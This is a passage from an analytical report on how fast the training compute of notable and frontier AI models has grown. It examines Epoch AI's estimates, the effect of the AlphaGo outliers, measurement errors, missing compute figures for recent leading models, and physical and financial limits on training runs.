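| Epoch AI, data to September 2025 | 428 notable | 2010–2025 | 4.7 | 5.4 |
| Our World in Data, 2026 | Notable | From 2010 | 4.3 | 5.7 |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | Top 5 language models | From 2020 | 5.0 | 5.2 |

The estimated growth of training compute for notable models has hardly changed since 2022, although it is now based on more than four times as many compute figures. The estimates for the largest models have changed much more.

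### More models or a longer period

The estimated growth rate of training compute fell from 11.5 to about 4.4 times a year between 2018 and 2022, which could have come from the added models or the added years. To separate these effects, Sevilla and colleagues fitted a line to their own data for only OpenAI's period, from AlexNet to AlphaZero in December 2017. They had 31 systems for those years, about twice as many as OpenAI, and found a doubling time of 3.7 months, or growth of 9.5 times a year. When they extended the period to February 2022, the doubling time rose to 5.7 months, or growth of 4.3 times a year.

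Adding more models therefore explains only a small part of the change in estimated growth. Judging by the data available at the time, OpenAI's figure was roughly right for prominent systems from 2012 to 2017, but the trend didn't continue.

Models from December 2017 to February 2022, fitted separately, had a doubling time of 4.5 months, or growth of 6.3 times a year. Growth was faster in each part than over the whole period, so the lower overall estimate didn't simply come from adding slower years. Each part can have faster growth than the whole because two lines fitted separately don't have to meet. The first line reaches about 10²¹ FLOP in December 2017, and the second starts at about 5 × 10¹⁹, 20 times lower. A single line through all the data spans this drop, so it is flatter than either separate line.

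The first period has 31 models in just over five years, and the second has 62 in just over four, so the later data may include more small projects. Such a change can lower the measured growth rate even if every compute figure is right, so the drop probably doesn't mean that developers suddenly used less compute.

For example, suppose a database contains models spread evenly over six years, with training compute growing fivefold each year. Half of the models from the last two years are small ones that used a hundredth of the compute on the trend line, and the compilers recorded no such models from earlier years. The small models lower the geometric mean for the last two years by a factor of 10, and the estimated growth drops from fivefold to threefold a year.

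Sevilla and colleagues discussed this problem in an appendix. If compilers added less-cited papers equally across all years, the line would move down without changing slope. But obscure papers from recent years are easier to find than those from decades ago. Changes to the notability criteria, such as the higher citation threshold, could also affect new and old models differently.

### Different groups of models

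Training compute also grew at different rates for different kinds of model. In the 2022 data, Sevilla and colleagues found that it grew by a factor of 5.7 per year for 36 language models and 4 per year for 25 vision models. They found no consistent trend for 13 game-playing systems, where the 95% interval included a decline in compute.

Epoch AI found a bigger difference in 2024. The training compute of notable language models had grown 9.5 times a year since June 2017, when Google researchers published the Transformer. Epoch attributes this rate to language models starting far below the largest models in other fields and catching up around mid-2020, at about the time of GPT-3. Compute growth for the top 10 language models then slowed to 5 times a year. Extrapolating the earlier rate would have treated a one-time catch-up as a lasting trend.

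Growth estimates are least reliable for the smallest groups of models. According to the same Epoch AI analysis, the training compute of OpenAI's main GPT models grew by a factor of 10.9 a year, but that estimate is based on only five data points and has a 90% interval from 4 to 63. With all of OpenAI's top models included, the factor was 5.3. It was 4.9 for Google DeepMind and 7.1 for Meta.

The exact cutoff for frontier models hardly affects the estimated growth rate. When Epoch AI tried every cutoff from the top 5 to the top 20, estimated growth in training compute since 2010 stayed between 5.15x and 5.44x per year.

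Missing fields can unintentionally change which models an estimate covers. Epoch AI split the growth in training compute of top-10 models since 2018 into faster chips (1.41 times a year), more chips (1.69 times) and longer training (1.53 times). These rates multiply to 3.6, but recorded compute grew 4.2 times a year. The three fields are blank for different models, so each rate describes a slightly different group. When Epoch used only models with all three values, multiplied those values for each model and fitted a trend to the products, it found growth of 4.3 times a year, close to the direct estimate of 4.2.

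### AlphaGo

AlphaGo Zero and the slightly earlier AlphaGo Master have affected growth estimates for the largest models more than any other entries. In 2024, Rahman and colleagues described them as the first models above 10²³ FLOP, with more than ten times the compute of any earlier model.

A point's influence on the slope depends on how far its date is from the middle of the period. AlphaGo Zero was near the end of OpenAI's series, where a high value makes the line steeper. In a series that starts in 2016 or 2017, the same point is near the beginning and makes the line flatter. The stall Lyzhov reported depended entirely on AlphaGo Zero, since the comparison started there.

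Epoch AI tested this influence in 2024 with two kinds of fit to the top-10 models. The first allowed the line to change slope once, and the second also allowed it to jump up or down at that point. The fits placed this break in 2018. The table gives the growth rate after the break, with 90% intervals.

| | Bend only | Bend and jump |
|---|---|---|
| With both AlphaGo models | 3.3 (2.8 to 4.1) | 4.4 (3.7 to 5.3) |
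| Without them | 4.2 (3.6 to 4.9) | 4.8 (3.8 to 6.0) |

Although the AlphaGo models came out in 2017, they lower the estimated growth rate after 2018 if the fitted line can bend but not jump. The second part of the line must then start where the first part ends, and the two high data points raise that point, which makes the second part less steep. Epoch preferred the rate of 4.2 because it considers the AlphaGo models unrepresentative. Most of their compute went into simulating games to produce training data.

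All four rates in the table come from the same database, so a statement such as "frontier compute has grown 4 times a year since 2018" depends partly on a decision about two models. Epoch says it isn't confident in its interpretation.

Since then, the entries have changed. The table behind the later Epoch AI estimate lists AlphaGo Zero at 6.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP and AlphaGo Master at 3.4 × 10²⁰. OpenAI estimated that AlphaGo Zero used 300,000 times as much compute as AlexNet, which implies about 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP, over 200 times Epoch's figure. That gap is larger than the factor of about 30 allowed for even a Speculative estimate. Epoch gives no reason for the change. It may now leave out the compute used for simulated games, or one set of figures may be wrong.

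With the new values, AlphaGo Zero would have used 1,400 times as much compute as AlexNet instead of 300,000 times, and a line through just those two systems would rise by a factor of 4.2 a year instead of 12. GPT-3 would have used about 480 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, so Lyzhov's comparison would no longer show a stall in growth.

But even with lower AlphaGo figures, the rapid growth that OpenAI saw remains. Google's translation system GNMT, from September 2016, is listed at 6.6 × 10²¹ FLOP in the same table. That is 14,000 times AlexNet's figure from four years earlier, or growth of about 11 times a year.

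The new AlphaGo figures don't remove the apparent stall either, but they move it from 2017–2020 to 2016–2019, and a jump seems to follow. In that table, the record rose from GNMT's 6.6 × 10²¹ to only 8.7 × 10²¹ by the summer of 2019, then reached GPT-3's 3.1 × 10²³ within a year.

### Whether there were three eras

Sevilla and colleagues divided the history of training compute into an era before deep learning, a deep learning era from about 2010, and a large-scale era from late 2015. In their summary, they called this one of the study's "more speculative contributions".

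The evidence for faster growth after about 2010 is strong. Compute grew by a factor of about 1.5 a year before then and over 4 a year afterwards, and Sevilla and colleagues got almost the same rates when they moved the break to 2012. OpenAI had reported a similar contrast in its addendum. Many early figures are accurate only to an order of magnitude, but they span more than 50 years, so even a tenfold error at one end of the trend line would change its slope by only about 0.02 orders of magnitude a year.

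The date and sharpness of the change are less certain. The data include only 19 early systems and show no jump around 2010. Epoch AI later suggested that growth may have been accelerating smoothly over the whole history.

The large-scale era was always less well supported, because Sevilla and colleagues first picked its models by eye and then chose a statistical threshold that reproduced the selection. They counted a model as large-scale if the logarithm of its compute was more than 0.76 standard deviations above the average for its time. Lowering the threshold to 0.6 and 0.54 increased the estimated doubling time only from 10.3 months to 10.7 and 11.6 months, respectively.

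This test shows that the growth rate doesn't depend much on the threshold, but not that large-scale models form a separate group, because a researcher can fit a line to the highest points in any scattered set. The 95% intervals for the two doubling times also overlapped, running from 7.7 to 17.1 months for large-scale models and from 4.3 to 9.0 months for regular-scale ones.

Two separate trends with those slopes couldn't have lasted long. In early 2022, the large-scale line was about 40 times higher than the regular-scale line, but it was growing by a factor of only 2.3 a year, compared with 4.3 for the regular-scale line. At those rates, the lines would have met in about six years, and the average milestone model would then have used as much compute as the flagship projects.

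Later data did not support the original trend for large-scale models. In 2024, Epoch AI replaced its definition of "large-scale" with the top 10 models by training compute, which is simpler and less sensitive to outliers. Applying the old definition to the new data gave growth of 3.7 times a year, compared with 2.3 in the earlier study. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the newer one covers 2010 to 2024 and the earlier one 2016 to 2022. However, training compute for top-10 models released since 2018 grew 4.2 times a year, about as fast as for notable models overall.

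Later data also make it less clear that the large-scale era began suddenly. In the 2022 study, the trend line for record-setting models had reached only about 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP before the first AlphaGo. The later Epoch AI table includes SNM-skip, a language model from December 2014, at 3.0 × 10²⁰ FLOP. The first AlphaGo, ten months later, set a new record at 3.8 × 10²⁰ FLOP, only slightly more than SNM-skip. The largest models still use far more compute than typical ones, but a separate era no longer best describes that gap.

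### Real changes at the frontier

Some of the slowdown is probably real. For top-10 models from 2010 to 2024, Epoch AI found that a line with a bend fitted better than a straight one in all 1,000 bootstrap samples, with or without the AlphaGo models. Lohn's 2023 analysis of Epoch's data had also found a slowdown after around 2017. Across all notable models, a bend improved the fit in only 42% of samples, so a straight line is good enough.

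Epoch's tentative explanation is that early deep learning experiments were small compared with the computing power already available, so developers could scale up quickly by using more of it. Beyond about 10²² FLOP, they needed large dedicated clusters and better chips, which took longer to build. Sevilla and colleagues had suggested other causes for slow growth among the largest models, including the chip shortage of 2020 to 2022, limited budgets and large models that companies kept secret. Secret models would leave a gap in the data, and the growth rate alone isn't enough to tell that gap from a real slowdown.

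Another way to check a growth rate is to see whether it predicts later records. Starting from GPT-3, Epoch AI calculated that growth of 4 times a year would lead to 10²⁵ FLOP by the release of GPT-4 in March 2023, and growth of 5 times a year would lead to 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The estimate for GPT-4 is between the two, at 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The method was about as accurate for Gemini Ultra, which Google released that December.

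This is a weak test, because the data behind the growth rates included both GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra. Using only data from before GPT-3, Epoch found that training compute grew by a factor of 3.2 a year for notable models and 6.9 a year for frontier models. Those rates would have put GPT-4 between 8 × 10²⁴ and 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and Gemini Ultra between 2 × 10²⁵ and 2.7 × 10²⁶. The compute estimates for both models fall within these ranges, but the range for Gemini Ultra covers more than a factor of ten.

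The same calculation gives a less favorable result for 2026. Growth of 5 times a year from GPT-3 would have brought the record to about 8 × 10²⁷ FLOP by September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. The database's estimate for that model, its highest for any model, is 9.4 × 10²⁶, an eighth as much. Even growth of 4 times a year would have led to twice that estimate. The record has grown about 3.6 times a year since GPT-3.

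Most of the shortfall is recent. From GPT-3 to Grok 4 in July 2025, the training compute record grew by a factor of 4.2 a year. In the 14 months from Grok 4 to GPT-6 Astra, it slightly less than doubled. Developers may have slowed down, but many leading models released since 2025 have no compute figure, so the true record could be higher. GPT-3 was also unusually large for its time, which makes growth measured from it look slower. A line fitted to the top 5 models depends less on any single model.

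### How errors in the entries affect the slope

An error in one entry usually has little effect on the estimated growth rate. The Epoch AI table lists GPT-4.5 at 2.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP, over three times the benchmark-based estimate on Epoch's list from mid-2025. In a fit to 40 models spread evenly from 2020 to late 2025, that correction would raise the growth rate from 5.0 to about 5.1 times a year.

If all the entries have independent errors, some too high and others too low, the errors partly cancel. For models spread evenly over a period, the uncertainty that they add to the slope is approximately:

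standard error of slope = s × √12 / (L × √n)

Here, s is the standard deviation of the errors in orders of magnitude, L is the length of the period in years, and n is the number of models. A Likely entry has a 90% interval of one order of magnitude either way, so s is 1 / 1.645, or 0.61, if the errors are normally distributed. With 50 models over six years, the standard error is 0.61 × 3.46 / (6 × 7.07), or about 0.05. The table compares the three grades for a true growth rate of 5 times a year.

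| Grade of all 50 entries | s | Standard error of slope | 90% interval for growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 0.29 | 0.02 | 4.6 to 5.5 |
| Likely | 0.61 | 0.05 | 4.1 to 6.0 |
| Speculative | 0.91 | 0.07 | 3.8 to 6.6 |

Even 50 Speculative entries would therefore be enough to distinguish growth of 5 times a year from doubling every two years, but not from growth of 4 times a year.

Doubling the period covered halves the standard error of the estimated growth rate, while doubling the number of models reduces it by only 29%. Estimates from short periods are therefore very uncertain. For notable models from February 2022 to May 2024, Epoch AI found growth of 4.4 times a year, with a 90% interval from 1.5 to 11.8. Two years of data can't show whether growth has recently sped up or slowed down.

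The interval for notable models comes mostly from real differences between the models. They are typically 1.8 orders of magnitude from the trend line, so errors of 0.61 orders of magnitude would account for only about a tenth of the squared scatter. Top-10 models are more alike. Without the two AlphaGo systems, they are typically about 0.7 orders of magnitude from the line, and errors at the Likely grade could account for most of that distance. Better estimates would therefore narrow the interval for top-10 models much more than the interval for notable models.

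Independent errors are already part of the scatter around the line, so a bootstrap includes them. To be safe, Sevilla and colleagues added more noise by multiplying every compute figure by a random number between ½ and 2 in each repetition. They chose this range because two ways of estimating the same model's compute had differed by about that much. The range corresponds to an s of 0.17, which is less than the s for today's Confident grade.

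Shared errors are more serious because they don't cancel and bootstrapping doesn't detect them. On the page with 428 models, Epoch AI states that it assumes its estimates are unbiased, meaning that they aren't too high or too low on average. If every estimate were a third of the true value, the line would move down but its slope would stay the same. The slope changes only if the bias changes over time.

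Suppose training compute grew by a factor of 5 each year for six years, but every estimate from the last two years is three times too low. The average for those two years falls by 0.48 orders of magnitude. If the models are spread evenly over the six years, the slope of the fitted trend falls by two-ninths of that amount, from 0.70 to 0.59 orders of magnitude per year. The measured growth rate is then a factor of 3.9 per year, and the doubling time rises from 5.2 to 6.1 months. The same error in the first two years would raise the measured growth rate to a factor of 6.4 per year, and in the middle two years it would have no effect.

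Adding more models doesn't reduce this bias. With 5,000 models, the result would still be 3.9, but the confidence interval around that wrong number would be much narrower. All the estimates in the example could also be graded Confident, since a factor of three is within that grade's range.

Errors of this kind are plausible for recent models. If leaving out reinforcement learning halved every compute figure from the last two years, growth of 5 times a year would appear as 4.3. Benchmark-based estimates can be too high when models become more efficient. Changing the mix of methods from year to year can also distort the estimated trend, even if each method works as documented.

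## Leading models that have no compute figure

About half of the 1,102 notable models in Epoch's database have no figure for training compute, and many of those are the newest leading models, as Our World in Data pointed out in December 2026. *AI leaders say they want to be transparent* (Ritchie, 2026) includes a timeline of leading models. No developer has reported total training compute for any of them, and almost all those from the past year lack even a rough estimate. The most recent part of the frontier trend therefore depends on very few models.

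Ritchie also writes that the missing models are "predominantly the frontier models". That is probably an exaggeration, because around 550 models are missing and companies have released far fewer frontier models than that.

Developers seem to be getting more secretive. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Xiong, Liang and Bommasani, 2025) reports that companies' average openness score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Training compute was among the subjects companies disclosed least about. Some of the drop may come from changes to the index, which in 2025 added indicators and covered Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time.

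### The call for publication

Our World in Data wants companies to publish the missing compute totals. Ritchie, Ortiz-Ospina and Bachler (2026), in *AI leaders say they want transparency*, argue that AI progress comes from compute and from "know-how", which includes better algorithms and ways to get more out of the same chips. Compute depends on a few chip factories, and on power plants and grid connections that can take years to build. Governments can also restrict access to chips. If most recent progress came from compute, these limits could slow further progress. Know-how doesn't have these limits, so if most progress came from it, capabilities could keep improving quickly and leave governments little time to react.

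Published totals would let researchers compare models that used similar amounts of compute. If a 2026 model did much better than a 2025 model trained with the same number of operations, the improvement would have to come from something other than the amount of training compute.

Epoch AI thinks OpenAI probably used less compute to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, but more to develop it once experiments are included. Developers find better methods by running experiments, so GPT-5's better results may have depended on that extra compute. Projections put OpenAI's spending on research and development compute at about $9 billion in 2025, up from $5 billion in 2024. Comparing only the final training runs would make GPT-5's better results look like a gain in know-how alone. To separate the effects of know-how and compute, researchers would also need to know how much compute went into experiments.

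Ritchie says companies could release their training compute totals immediately, since they already need them for regulators. Kevin Lacker, a reader of Ritchie's newsletter, objected that companies count FLOP in different ways, so their figures wouldn't be comparable. Lacker added that an operation on an old A100 isn't worth as much as one on Nvidia's newer systems.

Companies count compute differently, but even inconsistent reports would be a large improvement on Epoch's estimates, which can be off by a factor of 30. In the earlier example, the developer's total for everything was only 1.6 times its total for the final pretraining run. Companies could make their reports more comparable by listing what they counted. The point about chips is weaker, because a faster chip does more operations per second but doesn't change how many operations a calculation needs. The number format matters more,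 and the database doesn't adjust for it, so a useful report would state it.

Some companies have started to publish related measurements. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a measure of how Anthropic divides its compute. OpenAI and Anthropic have also released curves of pretraining loss, which measures how poorly a model predicts text before any reinforcement learning. Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, in response to OpenAI's. Loss alone doesn't reveal training compute, because better methods also lower it.

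Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reported that Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, also said most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10²⁶ FLOP. Anthropic later clarified that this includes reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the discussion site LessWrong.

Kaplan's statement set only a loose limit, but it was still informative. In a reply to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov explained that he had guessed Anthropic's Opus 4 models took about as much compute as 50,000 H100s would provide. He halved the number of chips after the statement.

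### How the gap affects measured growth

Epoch picks the frontier subset by ranking models by compute, so a model without a compute figure can't enter it, however large the model is. A smaller model then takes its place.

Suppose the eight largest models of a year used 10, 8, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The true top five have a geometric mean of 6.3 × 10²⁶. If nobody can estimate the compute of the models at 10, 8 and 5, the database's top five will be the models at 6, 4, 3, 2 and 1.5. Their geometric mean is 2.9 × 10²⁶, less than half the true value.

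Such a shortfall changes the slope of the trend line because the gap is much wider for recent models. If the shortfall affected only the last two years of a six-year trend, true growth of 5 times a year would appear as 4.2 times. More data on smaller models wouldn't help, because those models wouldn't be in the top five.

Missing figures for leading models also distort the trend for all notable models. Leading models usually take far more compute than the average notable model, even when they don't set a record, so leaving out the recent ones makes growth look slower. Leaving out small recent models would make it look faster.

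The available figures also overrepresent companies that reveal more about their training runs. The seven models with the highest estimates all come from OpenAI, xAI, Meta or Google. Anthropic's absence from this group doesn't prove that its largest models used less compute, although Kaplan's statement makes it likely that most of its 2026 models did.

Missing figures can also make a forecast impossible to check. Epoch AI extrapolated from Grok 3, the first model it estimated to be above 10²⁶ FLOP, and predicted about 30 such models by the start of 2027. The count covers only notable models whose compute Epoch can estimate. If it is below 30, developers may have trained fewer large models or disclosed less.

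### From Grok 4 to GPT-6 Astra

Only limited conclusions can be drawn from the top of the list, as the two most recent record holders show. Epoch estimates about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Grok 4, from July 2025, and 9.4 × 10²⁶ for GPT-6 Astra, from September 2026. That is a 1.9-fold increase in 14 months, whereas growth of 5 times a year would have produced a 6.5-fold increase, to about 3.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

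Growth may have slowed, a larger model may be missing from the list, or at least one of the estimates may be wrong. The uncertainty in the estimates is large enough to explain the whole shortfall. If both entries were graded Confident and their errors were independent, the 90% interval for the increase would run from 0.4 to 8.9 times. That range includes 6.5, but also values below 1, which would mean Astra used less compute than Grok 4. With two Likely entries, the interval would run from 0.07 to 49 times.

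Our World in Data announced the Astra figure without giving its basis or confidence grade. The figure must be Epoch's estimate, since OpenAI hasn't reported a total. The public evidence is mostly about hardware. OpenAI said that Astra was its largest training run so far and used more than 100,000 GPUs at its Stargate site in Texas, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* (2026) quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, as saying no earlier run had used that many.

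Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, identified the chips as Grace Blackwells in NVLink72 racks. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) noted that his "100K+" could refer to chips or to 72-chip racks. OpenAI's statement makes clear that the number refers to chips.

Each chip has a peak speed of about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers. At 40% utilization, 100,000 of them would do this much in a day:

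100,000 × 2.5 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 86,400 = 8.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP

They would reach Epoch's figure in 109 days, a normal length for a large run. But OpenAI may have trained Astra for longer. *GPT 6*, a page on LifeArchitect.ai, gives unofficial dates of about January 2026 for the start of training and about July for the end of pretraining. Six months at the same speed would come to 1.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP. With 8-bit numbers, which double the peak speed, the total could be 3.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP, almost exactly the amount expected from growth of 5 times a year.

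Benchmark scores can't narrow this range. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3. At scores this close to 100%, even a large difference in training compute would barely change the result.

Under the source-based definitions that Our World in Data displays, an estimate from this evidence would probably be graded Likely, which covers "a vague but trustworthy source". The 90% interval would then run from 9.4 × 10²⁵ to 9.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. If Epoch had to guess the training time with little evidence, the estimate could instead be graded Speculative.

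A larger model could also be missing, but the companies' statements rule out some candidates. OpenAI described Astra as its largest run, which excludes all its earlier models. Kaplan's limit of 10²⁶ FLOP, about a ninth of Astra's estimated total, excludes most Claude models from 2026. Nesov pointed out that "most" means Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, could exceed that limit. As an example, he supposed that Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which would still be less than a third of Astra's figure. Google and xAI also have enough chips for a larger run.

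### GPT-5 and the case for a real slowdown

The best evidence that growth slowed comes from GPT-5. OpenAI had used about 100 times as much compute for each whole-numbered GPT model as for the previous one. According to Transformer, GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP to continue this pattern. GPT-5 probably used less compute than GPT-4.5, which Epoch now estimates at 2.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

Epoch AI attributes this to the techniques behind reasoning models. Tripling the compute for post-training had become at least as useful as tripling it for pretraining, and it cost far less because post-training had been a small share of total training compute. OpenAI could in principle have applied the new techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but that would have taken more experiments and more high-quality training data, and Anthropic's models were already beating OpenAI's at coding. Epoch thinks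 OpenAI therefore scaled up post-training on a smaller model as far as it could in the time available.

In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most state-of-the-art models, including GPT-5, used less than three times GPT-4's training compute, by Epoch's estimate. Growth of 5 times a year would have multiplied compute by about 56 over that period. The largest models did grow that quickly, according to Epoch, but they weren't necessarily the best. Llama 4 Behemoth, for example, used more than three times GPT-4's compute without clearly outperforming the best models from other companies.

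This weakens the case that missing figures have hidden much larger training runs. If the best models of 2025 and 2026 were mostly moderate in size, many of those without figures wouldn't have made the top five, so adding them wouldn't change the frontier trend. Kaplan's statement supports this, since some of the Claude models below 10²⁶ FLOP had advanced the frontier of capabilities.

Epoch didn't expect the slowdown to last. In September 2025, it argued that post-training would soon make up a large share of total training compute, so developers could no longer scale up post-training cheaply. It predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5, and OpenAI's description of Astra as its largest run confirms this prediction.

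How quickly OpenAI returned to larger runs depends on which of Epoch's two figures for GPT-4.5 is right. With the current figure of 2.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP, Astra used 4.5 times as much compute as GPT-4.5, or growth of 2.7 times a year, which would indicate a clear slowdown. With the benchmark-based figure of 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP from mid-2025, Astra used 15 times as much, or growth of 6 times a year, which would be above the long-run trend.

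Records also tend to rise in steps, because a developer can train a much larger model once a new cluster is ready. Huang said another 400,000 GPUs would come online after Astra. If OpenAI used all of them for a run of the same length, it would take about four times Astra's compute, and the 14 months since Grok 4 would look like a pause. Developers could also decide to wait. The Next Web reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expected voluntary slowdowns to become common, and Nesov mentions a pretraining run that Anthropic has delayed until January 2027.

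Some slowdown from mid-2025 seems likely, because Epoch's explanation for GPT-5 fits what Anthropic has disclosed about its own models. The available figures are too uncertain to measure the slowdown.

### Limits from chips, spending and training time

Outside evidence can at least show which totals are possible. Juniewicz and You estimate in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026) that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, down from about 6 times in 2023. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they aren't statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. The total computing power of AI chips in existence has grown somewhat faster, about 3.3 times a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*.

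If the compute used in the largest training run grows fivefold a year and chip sales grow 2.5-fold, the run's share of new computing power doubles every year. This can't continue indefinitely, but it doesn't have to stop soon. Epoch AI estimates that most AI compute doesn't go to the leading developers, so they can grow faster than the supply by taking a larger share of it. Epoch thinks they could reach the limit of this within a few years. Faster growth in chip production would then require dramatic economic changes, because companies already invest nearly $1 trillion a year in AI infrastructure.

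The largest data center gives a more direct limit on the compute of a single model. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that xAI's Colossus 2 had the computing power of 1.5 million H100s, about six times that of the 100,000 chips OpenAI reported for Astra. In 100 days at 40% utilization and 16-bit precision, the site could do about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. A run of 3.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, the total that growth of 5 times a year would have reached by September, would take about 64 days if xAI used the site for nothing else, so such a run was physically possible by November.

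This limit will soon loosen. Lee expects that by the end of 2027, Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin will be able to complete over 225 training runs of GPT-4's size each month. That is about 4.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP a month, or five times Astra's estimated total.

Company spending doesn't rule out a larger run either. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. It estimates that this spending is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Epoch also estimates that the computing power AI chips provide per dollar improves 1.49-fold a year. If the companies benefited fully from that improvement, compute would be growing about 6-fold a year at Anthropic and 4.5-fold at OpenAI. They could then increase the size of their training runs at close to the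 old rate without spending a larger share of their money on training.

At $2 per H100-hour and 40% utilization, a run of 3.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP would cost about $4.6 billion, roughly half of what Anthropic spent in that quarter. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 were trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, which at the same price would cost under $140 million per model, or 1.4% of the quarter's spending. A company's spending can therefore grow very quickly while most of its models' final training runs remain small, so spending is a poor guide to any one model's compute.

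Training time is harder to increase. Epoch AI found, based on 38 models, that the training time of frontier language models had grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020. It also estimated that runs longer than about 8.6 months (90% interval 6.1 to 14.2 months) aren't worthwhile, because a developer would do better to start later with better chips and algorithms and train for less time.

A simple calculation gives the same limit. Epoch assumes that better algorithms make a given amount of compute 3 times as useful each year, and that chips' performance per dollar improves 1.35 times. Together, a year's delay makes each dollar of training 4.05 times as productive. If a run must end on a fixed date and lasts L years, the developer has to choose its chips and methods L years earlier. The value of the run is then proportional to:

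L / 4.05ᴸ

This is highest when L = 1 / ln 4.05, which is 0.715 years, or 8.6 months. The calculation assumes the developer can't improve anything during the run, but Epoch thinks developers can in practice add newly bought chips partway through.

If Epoch's trend continues, training runs will reach their maximum length around May 2027, with a 90% interval of August 2025 to September 2029. Once runs stop getting longer, growth in training compute would fall from 5 times a year to about 3.6, unless developers added chips faster.

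The limit also helps to judge the highest possible figures for Astra. In 8.6 months at 40% utilization, 100,000 Blackwell chips could do about 2.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP with 16-bit numbers. OpenAI would have needed about 145,000 chips to reach 3.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP in that time, or would have had to do much of the training with 8-bit numbers.
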